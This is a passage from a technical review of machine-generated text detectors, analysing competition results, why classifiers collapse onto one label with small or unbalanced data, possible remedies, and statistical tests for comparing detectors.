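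The benchmark also used a small Qwen model to rewrite ChatGPT answers in a more human style. One round of light rewriting mostly made the texts easier to detect, perhaps because it added patterns typical of the rewriting model. The paper says this held "without exception", but DistilBERT's ROC-AUC on HC3 fell from 0.990 to 0.951. A second, heavier round lowered it to 0.857, and the share of machine texts that DistilBERT detected fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. RoBERTa's ROC-AUC fell only from 0.990 to 0.962.

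### PAN 2026

Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, reproduces the final leaderboard of the next competition. The organisers ran the 2025 winner again as a baseline:

| Rank | Detector | Mean | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team "suspiciously-coherent" | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| 2 | Thorat's ModernBERT, calibrated | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| 3 | Team "plagiarism-detector-com-reg2" | 0.968 | 0.997 |
| – | 2025 winner | 0.968 | 0.995 |
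| 4 | Team "dsgt-pan-26" | 0.921 | 0.981 |
| 7 | Writerslogic | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| – | PPMd compression | 0.814 | 0.783 |
| – | Same label for every text | 0.728 | 0.500 |

Macko's detector was a year old and still beat all but the top few entries, so what it had learned carried over to a new test set. Its fall from 0.989 to 0.968 doesn't measure how much harder detection became, because the test set changed. The scoring may have changed too, since PAN averaged over subsets in 2025, while the bottom row is consistent with scoring a single pool of texts, 74.9% of them machine-written. The leaderboard doesn't include the TF-IDF SVM, so there is no 2026 score to show whether simple n-grams stayed competitive.

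The Writerslogic system combines a fine-tuned DeBERTa with two classifiers that use TF-IDF values of words and characters, one of which also uses 44 style features. Its score fell from 0.979 on the 2025 test set to 0.891 on the new one, though *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* presents this result as confirmation that the system's features carry over to other genres. The evidence is only indirect, because the paper doesn't report how much the n-grams or style features contributed.

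Thorat concentrated on the training data. A BERT model with only four million weights had reached a ROC-AUC of 0.967 on RAID, which made Thorat suspect that many corpora contain superficial clues. To find out which corpora teach something more general, Thorat trained the same tiny network on samples of five of them and tested each version on all five. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

| Training corpus | Same corpus | Average of the other four |
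|---|---|---|
| LLMTrace | 0.963 | 0.905 |
| DACTYL | 0.942 | 0.892 |
| MAGA-Bench | 0.991 | 0.871 |
| Personagen and Stack Exchange | 1.000 | 0.790 |
| DetectRL | 0.984 | 0.762 |

The network trained on DACTYL had the lowest score on its own corpus but the second-highest average on the others. The averages aren't strictly comparable, since each leaves out a different corpus. But the gap between the DACTYL and DetectRL networks is just as clear on MAGA-Bench alone, where they scored 0.943 and 0.644. DetectRL supplied the most training texts of the five corpora, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its poor result.

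Thorat then pooled LLMTrace, DACTYL and MAGA-Bench and ran the five tiny networks on every text. Thorat removed texts that several networks confidently misclassified, since these were likely to be outliers or mislabelled, and fine-tuned ModernBERT and DeBERTa on the remaining texts, about 1.17 million.

DeBERTa's ROC-AUC on the 2026 test set was 0.989, but its mean score was 0.882. The scores imply that it missed about 27% of machine texts and flagged almost no human ones, so its threshold was too high for this test set. The same model and threshold had a mean score of 0.977 on the 2025 test set.

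For ModernBERT, Thorat added a calibration step that adjusts the scores using labelled texts from 13 other sources, including PAN's 2025 training data. This raised the mean on PAN's 2026 test set from 0.960 to 0.974, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.911 on that year's ELOQUENT texts. Because calibration learns from labelled texts, it can also fail when new texts differ from those.

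## Why some combinations fail on small or unbalanced data

A trained detector has collapsed when it gives all or nearly all texts the same label. It can still have high accuracy if the data is unbalanced. For example, if a test set has 900 human texts and 100 machine texts, a detector that labels them all "human" is 90% accurate but misses every machine text.

| Score of a detector that always answers "human" | 900 human, 100 machine | 500 human, 500 machine |
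|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Recall on machine texts | 0 | 0 |
| F1, human class | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| F1, machine class | 0 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.474 | 0.333 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the two recalls) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Balanced accuracy shows collapse most directly, because a classifier that puts every text in one class scores 0.5 whatever the class mix. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses it as the main measure, partly because errors on new kinds of text often go mostly in one direction. On a balanced test set, complete collapse also gives macro precision of 0.25, macro recall of 0.50 and macro F1 of 0.33, a pattern readers can recognise in published tables.

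### Why the more common label wins

Bayes' rule shows how the class mix enters a detector's decision. For a text with representation *x*,

P(machine | *x*) / P(human | *x*) = [P(*x* | machine) / P(*x* | human)] × [P(machine) / P(human)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 labels a text as machine-generated when they exceed 1. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely this representation is among machine texts as among human ones. The second is the prior odds, the ratio of machine to human texts in the training data. With nine human texts for every machine text, the prior odds are 1/9, so the detector flags a text only if its representation is more than nine times as likely among machine texts as among human ones.

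In logistic regression, the total *z* estimates the logarithm of the posterior odds:

*z* = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(1/9) = ln(likelihood ratio) − 2.20

If the features carry no information, the first term is zero and every text gets *z* = −2.20, or a score of 0.10, which is below the threshold.

Weak features give nearly the same result. Suppose a detector has one feature, which follows a bell curve of the same width in each class. The table shows the recall of the detector that makes the fewest errors, depending on how far apart the two curves are:

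| Distance between class averages, in standard deviations | ROC-AUC | Machine recall, equal classes | Machine recall, 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

At a distance of 1, the best possible accuracy is 90.1%, compared with 90.0% for always answering "human". A classifier that answers "human" almost every time is therefore maximizing accuracy correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure what the developer wanted.

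A single occurrence of even the strongest indicator in the naive Bayes model by Lorenz and colleagues would not overcome odds of 9 to 1. But likelihood ratios multiply when the evidence is independent, so three words that are each three times as frequent in machine text give a ratio of 27, which is enough. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) illustrated this with film reviews and a fake-news dataset, where accuracy rose when the classifier received more sentences at once. Short texts are therefore more prone to collapse than long ones.

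Imbalance harms a detector's ranking of texts much less. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) trained classifiers on about 1.8 million machine texts and only 5,261 human ones, a ratio of roughly 340 to 1. Reducing the machine texts to 5,261 changed ROC-AUC by at most 0.001 for naive Bayes and random forests and by at most 0.018 for logistic regression. But 5,261 human texts is still a lot. If the smaller class has only 50 texts, the classifier may not learn what distinguishes them, and its ranking would then suffer too.

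### A good ranking with a useless threshold

One entry in PAN's 2025 competition labelled every test text "machine". *Application and Analysis of Roberta-base Model Fine Tuning Based on Data Enhancement* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a RoBERTa model fine-tuned with extra training data. On the final leaderboard by Bevendorff and colleagues, it has a false positive rate of 1.000, an F1 of 0.906 and a ROC-AUC of 0.864.

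The entry's F1 looks good because PAN averages scores over 11 test subsets, four of which contain only machine texts. PAN sets precision to 1 on those four, so always answering "machine" earns a perfect F1 there. Three more subsets are 87% to 96% machine text. Averaging the F1 of a constant "machine" answer over all 11 gives 0.906, which matches the published figure, and the same calculation reproduces the entry's C@1 of 0.848. The entry's overall mean of 0.870 placed it 21st of 24, ahead of the Binoculars baseline, even though it labelled every human text in the test as machine-written.

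The ROC-AUC shows that the entry's scores still contained useful information. On average over the subsets that contain both classes, the entry gave a machine text a higher score than a human text in about 86% of pairs, but all its scores were on the same side of 0.5. They were probably also close together, because a constant score of about 0.637 would reproduce both the leaderboard's Brier score of 0.827 and the 0.723 in the team's own paper, which appears to use a different test set. A threshold near 0.637, chosen using labelled texts, might have separated many human texts from machine ones.

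Huang and colleagues report a C@1 of 0.471 and an F1 of 0.64, which are the scores a classifier would get by labelling every text "machine" if 47.1% of the texts were machine-written. They don't recognise this collapse and take the F1 as a sign of little bias towards either class.

Imbalance in the training data can't be the whole cause. The team added and altered only machine texts, which lowered the human share from 38% to 30% and made the prior odds 7 to 3 in favour of "machine". If the scores for human and machine texts followed bell curves with a ROC-AUC of 0.864, those odds would lead the detector to flag about 41% of human texts, not all of them. The team also reported a validation F1 of 0.89, while a constant answer would score 0.78 on PAN's validation texts, so the detector apparently wasn't giving every text the same answer there. The change in the test texts or an error in converting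 the network's output to scores could account for the rest, but the team tested neither explanation.

Another entry in the same competition, a fine-tuned DistilBERT with five added style statistics, flagged 73% of human texts as machine-generated. Its ROC-AUC was only 0.591, so moving the threshold would mostly have traded false positives for missed machine texts.

#### One-sided errors on balanced data

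A change in topic or source can skew scores toward one class even when the classes are balanced. *Detecting the Machine* trained three classifiers on the same 22 text statistics from the ELI5 corpus and tested them on HC3. Scores for machine texts averaged 0.46 with logistic regression, 0.32 with an SVM and 0.29 with a random forest. At a threshold of 0.5, all three would miss many machine texts.

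*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more extreme cases when it ran ready-made detectors on sentences from academic papers. RADAR labelled almost every sentence machine-written, and Fast-DetectGPT labelled only a small portion machine-written, regardless of how many actually were. The study suggests that the detectors had been trained on general web text, but it didn't test this. It also gave the detectors only one sentence at a time.

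*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that English-trained detectors flagged human writers of Kazakh and also missed machine text. It traced most of the failures it found to three causes: nobody had calibrated the thresholds on Kazakh human writing, the detectors failed on text in another script, and the human and machine training texts differed in length, which led fine-tuned detectors to flag short human texts.

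### How small datasets make it worse

When the evidence is weak, unbalanced data leads a classifier to give every text the same label. The mechanisms below explain why the evidence may be weak, or why the classifier can't use it. Each heading indicates whether the effect has been measured in experiments or is an explanation based on how the method works.

#### Vectors trained on too few texts (measured, but not in detection)

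*Utility of General and Specific Word Embeddings for Classifying Translational Stages* (2017) trained fastText on 542 medical abstracts with 143,599 words, 4,054 of them distinct. The classifier did about as well as random guessing. The paper attributes this to the size of the dataset, since fastText has to learn useful vectors from the text. The essay study in the section on static vectors had about sixty times as many words.

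Barely trained word embeddings could lead a classifier to assign every text to the larger class. Word2Vec software starts each number in a 100-dimensional vector at a random value between −0.005 and 0.005. If training hardly moves these values, the averages of two 100-word texts differ by a distance of only about 0.004. For the texts' totals *z* to differ by 2, logistic regression needs weights whose squares add up to about 240,000. The standard penalty is half that sum, or 120,000. With 900 human and 100 machine texts, a perfect fit would reduce the total training loss by only 325, so the classifier keeps its weights near zero and relies on its constant, which favours the larger class.

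Rescaling the averages removes the problem with the penalty, but it doesn't add any information about which words are similar, so the vectors remain a random mixture of the word counts.

#### More features than examples (explanation)

If each training text contains an n-gram that none of the others has, a linear classifier can label them all correctly by giving each of these n-grams a weight with the right sign. This would work equally well with random labels, so a perfect training score is not evidence that the classifier will work on new texts.

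This mechanism causes overfitting, which can lead to collapse when the classes are unbalanced. A new text contains few of the memorised n-grams, so its total stays close to the constant and the classifier again predicts the more common label.

#### Naive Bayes with TF-IDF (gap measured, cause unexplained by experiment)

Naive Bayes estimates the frequency of a word *t* in a class as

P(*t* | class) = (total for *t* + α) / (total for all words + α*V*)

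where *V* is the vocabulary size. The constant α, usually 1, is called smoothing. It prevents a word that never occurred in one class from getting a probability of zero there. An α of 1 is small next to raw counts but large next to length-normalised TF-IDF values.

In a sample of 100 human and 100 machine texts of equal length, "emphasized" might occur once in each of 80 machine texts and 10 human ones. With counts, the ratio of the smoothed frequencies is 81/11, or 7.4, and the word's weight is 2.0. If each occurrence instead has a TF-IDF value of 0.07, the totals are 5.6 and 0.7, so the ratio falls to 6.6/1.7, or 3.9, and the weight to 1.36.

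The classifier then multiplies the word's weight by its value in the new text. One occurrence of "emphasized" adds 2.0 to the total with counts but only 0.095 with TF-IDF. TF-IDF doesn't shrink the prior, so odds of 9 to 1 against "machine" subtract 2.20 in both cases. One occurrence almost cancels the prior with counts, but it takes 23 with TF-IDF.

This would explain why naive Bayes lost ten points with TF-IDF in the test by Lorenz and colleagues, whose training data had up to 13 machine versions of each human article. They measured the gap but didn't look for its cause. Repeating the test with a much smaller α, and separately with equal priors, would show how much smoothing and unequal priors each contribute.

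#### Random forests on sparse counts (explanation, with little sign of collapse)

At each split in a tree, a random forest usually considers only a random sample of features, whose size is the square root of the total. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is 100 words. If 50 words in the vocabulary are informative, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of them. Most of the other words appear in very few texts, so splitting on one separates only a handful of texts and does little to distinguish the classes.

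A forest has many trees and each tree makes many splits, so this mostly slows learning. Random forests worked fine with word counts in the essay study, and the Malayalam results below show only small losses.

#### Unscaled inputs to kernel methods (gap measured, cause not isolated)

A common kernel for SVMs, the radial basis function (RBF), measures the similarity of two texts as

K(*x*, *y*) = exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²)

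where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between their representations. Suppose two texts have 2,000 and 2,100 characters and type-token ratios of 0.5 and 0.7. The squared differences are 10,000 and 0.04, so the kernel in effect compares only length. If γ is 1, the similarity is also practically zero. A new text is then unlike every training text, all the terms of the sum vanish, and the SVM gives every text the label of its constant. Scikit-learn's default adjusts γ to the overall spread of the data, which avoids the zeros, but length still dominates.

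In *Detecting the Machine*, an RBF SVM had a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on HC3, compared with 0.89 for logistic regression and 0.98 for a random forest on the same statistics. Scale doesn't affect trees, because each split only compares a value with a cut-off. The ranking is consistent with differences in feature scale hurting the SVM, but a fair test would require running the SVM with and without scaling.

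#### Unstable fine-tuning (measured outcome, disputed cause)

Fine-tuning starts with a randomly initialised classification layer and updates the weights once per batch of texts, so training on few texts for few passes gives few updates. If the learning rate is too high, a few large early updates can destroy what the network learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning can work on small data. Auletta (2026), in *Nicla at DeSegMa-IT*, tuned a DistilBERT detector for Italian on samples of 200 training and 100 validation texts, and the best of 20 trials was 92% accurate. That trial made five passes through the training texts in batches of four, or about 250 updates. Quaremba's RoBERTa had only about 94 updates, despite having far more texts. Auletta's training also raised the learning rate gradually during the first 19% of the updates and penalised large weights. The 92% somewhat overstates the detector's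 accuracy because Auletta used the same 100 validation texts to pick the best trial. The final detector, trained on the full training set, scored 92.4% on the competition's test data.

### 250 pairs of abstracts

Parimanoharan and Nawarathna (2025), in *Assessing Classical Machine Learning and Transformer-based Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Research Text*, compared word-count and BERT-based detectors on a small, balanced corpus. They collected 250 research abstracts published before 2010, had GPT-3.5 generate 250 more, and built a separate test set of about 200 texts. The table shows accuracy on the original corpus, then accuracy on the separate test set, and finally recall on machine texts.

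| Detector | Original corpus, % | Separate test, % | Machine recall, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, TF-IDF and parts of speech, logistic regression | 85.6 | 79.5 | 0.74 |
| Words and word pairs, LSTM | 57 | 45.7 | 0.68 |
| Frozen BERT, small neural classifier | 75 | 76.4 | 0.75 |
| BERT with n-gram counts | 90.7 | 53.3 | 0.34 |
| DistilBERT | 90 | 90.5 | 0.84 |

BERT with n-gram counts had the highest score on the original corpus but did little better than guessing on the separate test. There it flagged about a third of the machine texts and a quarter of the human ones as machine-generated, and most of its errors were machine texts it labeled human.

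The detector's design has at least three weaknesses. First, it joins BERT's CLS vector of 768 numbers to raw counts of every run of one to four words. A 200-word abstract contains 794 such runs, so 500 abstracts would produce well over 100,000 different ones without a limit, and the paper mentions none. Second, the raw counts can be larger than BERT's values, which lie between −1 and 1. Third, the network replaces negative outputs with zero just before classification. If both classes get negative outputs, they tie at zero and the network learns nothing from that text. Parimanoharan and Nawarathna measured the drop but didn't remove these weaknesses one at a time, so their results don't show which one caused it.

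Logistic regression also had more features than examples, but it lost only six points. Its features were standardised first, and it did not require training a neural network.

The LSTM had to learn its word vectors from at most 500 abstracts and never did much better than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 57% as the researchers changed its settings, including the threshold, but the gain did not carry over to new texts, which is a risk with a corpus this small.

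DistilBERT did best on the separate test. According to the paper, its pretrained layers stayed frozen and only the classification layers were trained, but the paper also describes the process as fine-tuning. If the layers were frozen, this result is good evidence that pretrained vectors work on small data. However, frozen BERT with a different classifier scored 14 points lower. Parimanoharan and Nawarathna later trained both detectors on a Kaggle dataset of 10,000 texts, where DistilBERT scored 88.7% and the BERT detector about 58%. A shortage of texts can't explain the BERT detector's low score, so its classifier was probably faulty.

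With about 200 test texts, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of nearly six points. The gap between DistilBERT and logistic regression is probably real, but the gap between logistic regression and frozen BERT could be due to chance.

### Product reviews in Malayalam and Tamil

Few published detectors that use static word vectors score near zero, and the clearest candidates come from a 2025 competition on product reviews in Malayalam and Tamil. Both datasets were balanced. The Malayalam set had 400 human and 400 machine reviews for training and 100 of each for testing, and the Tamil set had about 405 of each for training and 50 of each for testing.

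Barua, Muntaha and colleagues (2025), in *CUET_Absolute_Zero@DravidianLangTech 2025*, used Word2Vec vectors with a decision tree, a random forest, an SVM and XGBoost. Their F1 scores were 0.11 to 0.39 in Malayalam and 0.12 to 0.43 in Tamil. If the figures average the two classes, these scores can't result from assigning every text to one class, because that would give a macro recall of 0.50 on balanced data. The reported recalls are 0.09 to 0.23, low enough that reversing the predicted labels would produce a useful detector.

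At least five of the eight F1 scores are also impossible. F1 cannot exceed the average of precision and recall, but the Malayalam random forest has an F1 of 0.39 with a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.23. An error in the labels or the calculation is more likely than a failure of Word2Vec. Two other Malayalam results from Barua and colleagues, for an LSTM and a fine-tuned transformer called AI-Human-Detector, are consistent with collapse: both have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.33.

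Hasan, Sarker and colleagues (2025), in *CUET_NLP_FiniteInfinity@DravidianLangTech 2025*, tested a wider range of detectors on the same Malayalam reviews:

| Detector | Accuracy, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts or TF-IDF, seven classifiers | 57 to 69 | 57 to 69 |
| GloVe, CNN | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| GloVe, BiLSTM | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT | 78.8 | 78.6 |
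| Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Both GloVe detectors did about as well as word counts or better, so static vectors don't necessarily fail on 800 short texts. The random forest didn't collapse either, even though the TF-IDF table had empty columns and more columns (1,000) than reviews (800). Its F1 was 65%, compared with 66% for logistic regression and the SVM.

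The BiLSTM with attention gave nearly every review the same label. Its three published scores are consistent only with it recognising all 100 reviews of one class and three of the other. The paper doesn't report which class it mostly missed or where the word vectors came from. Llama gave all 200 reviews the same label.

Hasan and colleagues suspect that the language models overfitted, because the models did well on validation data, and also point to a lack of Malayalam in some models' training. Gemma succeeded on the same 800 reviews, so the small dataset alone wasn't enough to cause failure. Because the paper doesn't report repeated runs, it's unclear whether Llama would fail every time or failed once by chance.

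The length of the texts matters as well as their number. The 800 training reviews contain only about 10,300 words, with an average of 15 words in the human reviews and 10 in the machine ones. Word2Vec software normally discards words that occur fewer than five times, which would remove most of this vocabulary and leave very little data for training vectors on these reviews alone.

Results from other teams varied widely. Aftahee, Babu and colleagues (2025), in *CUET_NetworkSociety@DravidianLangTech 2025*, also used TF-IDF with 1,000 terms, but their naive Bayes detector had an F1 of 0.49 on Malayalam, compared with 0.62 for naive Bayes in Hasan's test. They had removed punctuation and numbers. Their DistilBERT reached 0.72 on Malayalam, while *Girma@DravidianLangTech 2025* (2025) reports 0.885 for a fine-tuned BERT. On Tamil, DistilBERT did better, with a reported 0.81 against 0.64 for BERT.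 Aftahee's confusion matrix implies a macro F1 of 0.75 for Tamil instead of 0.81, but that is still higher than BERT's score. A single fine-tuning result on 800 texts is therefore weak evidence about a model.

Detection has worked well on other small datasets in low-resource languages. *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) fine-tuned the multilingual encoder mDeBERTa on 1,800 human and 1,800 machine-generated texts in Urdu and reached an F1 of 91.3%.

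### Which remedy fixes which problem

#### Class weights and equal priors

Class weights correct the prior odds. If the developer multiplies the training loss of each machine text by nine, 100 machine texts count as much as 900 human ones. The ideal logistic regression then has prior odds of 1, which restores the 2.20 that the imbalance had subtracted from its log-odds. Setting equal priors in naive Bayes has the same effect.

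*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) combines balanced class weights with a linear SVM on 284 features. It also rescales every feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which addresses the separate problem of unequal scales. The researchers calculate the averages and deviations from the training set only and apply them unchanged to the test texts, which keeps information about the test set from leaking into training.

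If the vectors carry no information about whether a text is machine-generated, weighting the classes equally only turns a detector that labels every text "human" into one that labels texts at random. Class weights don't solve distribution shift either. Larson's PAN entry used them and still flagged 23% of human texts in the test as machine-generated.

#### Moving the threshold

When the classifier estimates probabilities well, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 has the same effect as class weights, without retraining. A score of 0.1 means posterior odds of 1 to 9, which here equal the prior odds, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A new threshold can also correct scores that a shift has pushed to one side, as long as the ranking is still good.

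*MoSEs* (2025) sets a threshold for each text according to its style. The method raised the average accuracy of a RoBERTa detector from 0.61 to 0.85 with only 200 reference texts. On one of the four datasets, the fixed threshold gave an accuracy of 0.555 and an F1 of 0.692, close to the 0.500 and 0.667 that always answering "machine" would give. But the method also trains XGBoost to make the decision, so some of the gain may come from new evidence in the style features rather than from adjusting the threshold.

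A low false positive rate is hard to verify on a small dataset. If a detector truly flags 1% of human texts, there is a 37% chance that it flags none of 100 human-written validation texts, and the developer could conclude that the threshold produces no false positives.

#### Resampling

Resampling also changes the prior odds, either by copying texts from the smaller class or by dropping texts from the larger one. It has to happen after the data are split. If a developer makes nine copies of each machine text and then divides the corpus at random into five parts for cross-validation, almost every machine text in a test part will have an identical copy in the training data. A detector can then get near-perfect recall by memorising the copies.

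Dropping texts to balance a dataset before the split doesn't leak copies into the test set, but it balances the test set too. *Distinguishing Human Generated Text From ChatGPT Generated Text Using Machine Learning* (2023) did this during preprocessing, so its precision applies to an even mix of human and machine texts. Precision can change a lot with the mix. The TF-IDF detector tested by Amangeldi and colleagues had a precision of 0.64 on machine texts when 27% of the texts were machine-written. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.83 on an even mix and 0.35 with nine human texts for every machine text.

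Training a detector on altered copies of texts carries another risk. Barua's team translated reviews into English and back to double their data. A machine-translated human review is still labelled "human", so the detector may learn to accept traces of machine-generated text as human.

#### Pretrained vectors

Pretrained vectors help when a corpus has too little text to learn what words mean. Thevakumar and Thevakumar (2025), in *RATHAN@DravidianLangTech 2025*, trained neural networks on embeddings from four pretrained encoders and combined their outputs. They reached an F1 of 90% for Malayalam, equal to Hasan's fine-tuned Gemma, and 73% for Tamil. Pretrained vectors don't change how common each class is, so an unbalanced corpus still needs class weights or a different threshold. The encoder must also have been trained on the language of the corpus.

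#### Stronger regularisation

A larger penalty on the weights reduces memorisation when there are more features than examples, but it also makes collapse more likely on unbalanced data. The penalty normally doesn't apply to the constant, so as the other weights shrink, every score moves towards the share of machine texts in the training data. Pooled vectors with tiny values need a weaker penalty, and the developer should rescale them first. Choosing the penalty by balanced accuracy on validation texts avoids favouring a detector that assigns nearly every text to the larger class.

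## How to compare results across classifiers

Suppose one paper trains logistic regression on TF-IDF values, another trains a random forest on fastText vectors, and the first reports higher accuracy. If *s* is a detector's score, A and B are the representations, and 1 and 2 are the classifiers, the gap between the two results has two parts:

*s*(A, 1) − *s*(B, 2) = [*s*(A, 1) − *s*(B, 1)] + [*s*(B, 1) − *s*(B, 2)]

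Suppose one paper tests representation A with classifier 1, and another tests representation B with classifier 2. The difference between their scores is the effect of switching from A to B with classifier 1, plus the effect of then switching from classifier 1 to classifier 2 with B. Calculating either effect requires a test of B with classifier 1, which neither paper ran, so the two papers can't show which representation is better.

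The student-essay study in the section on static vectors shows how much the choice of classifier can affect a comparison between representations. TF-IDF with XGBoost was 98.78% accurate, and ready-made fastText vectors with logistic regression were 89.88% accurate, a gap of 8.90 points. With XGBoost, the ready-made vectors scored between 96.24% and 97.42%, so the change of representation accounts for only 1.4 to 2.5 points of the gap, and the change of classifier accounts for the rest.

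Competition entries often differ in several ways at once. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *StylOch at PAN*, trained LightGBM on the frequencies of dictionary forms, parts of speech and grammatical relations in more than 560,000 texts, most of them from outside the competition. Their final mean score in PAN's 2025 competition was 0.897, compared with 0.922 for the baseline, which used TF-IDF with a linear SVM. The features, classifier and training data all differ from the baseline's, so the result doesn't show that grammatical features are worse than TF-IDF.

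### Every representation with every classifier

A crossed design makes results comparable across classifiers by testing every representation with every classifier on the same training and test texts. *Bag of words and embedding text representation methods* (Cichosz, 2023) used this design for a different task, sorting research articles by their relevance to a literature review. It paired seven kinds of representation, including word counts, Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText, with four classifiers.

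The essay study is also crossed, with eight representations and four classifiers. The best representation depended on the classifier:

| Classifier | Best representation | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | TF-IDF | 99.82 |
| Random forest | fastText skip-gram, trained on the essays | 98.03 |
| LightGBM | fastText skip-gram, trained on the essays | 98.83 |
| XGBoost | Word counts | 98.96 |

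The random forest did better with fastText than with TF-IDF, so TF-IDF's 1.8-point lead in the first two rows doesn't show that it is better in general.

The classifier also affects how much the representation seems to matter. All eight representations scored within three points of one another with XGBoost, but the gap between the best and worst was almost ten points with logistic regression.

*A Comparative Study of ML Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Essays* (Nechita and Raschip, 2025) tested each of three kinds of static word vectors with two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM. On validation essays, fastText had a higher ROC-AUC than GloVe with the GRU (0.972 vs. 0.959) but a lower one with the LSTM (0.955 vs. 0.964). Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the reversal could be due to chance.

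Not every representation can be paired with every classifier. Multinomial naive Bayes can't use word vectors with negative values, and a fine-tuned transformer has no separate classifier to swap. Jha's *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a student poster from the College of Wooster, partly addressed the second problem by giving TF-IDF the same tokens as a transformer. RoBERTa was 92.5% accurate and the TF-IDF detectors 76% to 80%, so Jha concludes that a model's architecture matters more than how it splits text into tokens. But RoBERTa was also pretrained on a huge amount of text. Testing the architecture alone would require training a transformer from scratch on the same data, as Tay and colleagues did with GPT-2-era text.

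#### Equal tuning and suitable cleaning

Using the same settings for every pairing can put some at a disadvantage. Logistic regression's default penalty, for example, can suit TF-IDF but be too strong for averaged word vectors. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each pairing and choose among them using validation texts. The essay study used default settings for logistic regression and random forests but carefully tuned LightGBM, so its comparisons between classifiers aren't entirely fair.

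Trying more settings also raises the best validation score by luck. With 100 validation texts and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is three percentage points. If 20 equally good settings made independent errors, the best score would be about 5.6 points too high on average. Real settings make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller, but a team that tries 20 settings for its own detector and one for the baseline still gives its detector an advantage. The final scores should come from texts that were not used to choose the settings.

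Cleaning the text identically for every detector can also be unfair, because lemmatising and removing punctuation handicap a transformer more than a word counter. All detectors should receive texts without leftover prompts and broken characters. Beyond that, researchers can prepare the text in the usual way for each representation and describe the differences, or run the whole comparison with both kinds of preparation.

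### Is a gap of four essays a difference?

With XGBoost, word counts scored 98.96% in the essay study and skip-gram vectors scored 98.91%. On about 8,745 test essays, that is 91 errors against 95. The 95% margin of error on an accuracy *p* measured on *n* texts is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which is about 0.2 points for each detector, four times the gap between them.

Comparing margins is a crude test because both detectors labelled the same essays. McNemar's test uses the pairing. As Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, describes it, the test ignores texts that both detectors label correctly or both get wrong. If *b* is the number of texts that only detector A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right, the statistic is

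χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The −1 is a continuity correction, which accounts for counts being whole numbers. A value above 3.84 means the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose detector A alone is right on 30 texts and detector B alone is right on 15. Then χ² = 14² / 45 = 4.36 and *p* is about 0.04. If the two detectors were equally accurate on texts of this kind, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

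Running the test on the essay study requires both detectors' predictions for each essay, but the error totals are enough to show that the gap is not significant. The difference *b* − *c* is 4, so *b* + *c* is at least 4 and χ² is at most 9/4 = 2.25, however much the two sets of errors overlap.

With logistic regression, by contrast, TF-IDF made about 16 errors and word counts about 83. χ² is at least 44, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, but a misprint is still possible.

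With a random forest, word counts, both versions of TF-IDF and skip-gram vectors were all within 0.31 points of one another, or about 27 essays. A gap of 27 essays could give a χ² anywhere from 1.8 to 25, depending on how many errors the detectors share, so it may or may not be statistically significant. Publishing each detector's score for every test text would let readers calculate the exact value.

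On a very small test set, a gap of several percentage points is weak evidence that one classifier is better than another. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays with Lexical Stylometric Features using Machine Learning*, Sumbula, Sulaiman and Ariffin (2026) tested three classifiers on 40 essays, all on the same prompt. Logistic regression got 38 right, an SVM 37 and a decision tree 36. They report that logistic regression performed best, but the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 84% to 99%. If two detectors disagree on 3% of texts and one is truly one percentage point more accurate, a study needs about 2,400 test texts for an 80% chance of finding the difference significant.

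#### Intervals and repeated training

An interval for the difference is more informative than a *p*-value because it shows how large the advantage might be. A simple way to get one is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate both detectors' scores on that sample and record the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the 30 and 15 texts in the example came from a test set of 1,000, A's lead would be 1.5 points and the interval about 0.2 to 2.8 points.

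Resampling to estimate a confidence interval should keep related texts together. If a corpus has 13 machine versions of each human article, all 14 texts share a subject, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a study of detectors on Kazakh text, resamples each source document together with the machine texts made from it.

Neither McNemar's test nor this bootstrap accounts for random variation in training. Dietterich lists four sources of random variation: the choice of test texts, the choice of training texts, randomness inside the training procedure, and wrong labels. Comparing two trained detectors on one test set can show which is better, but not whether the same representation and classifier would win again with different training texts or different random starting weights.

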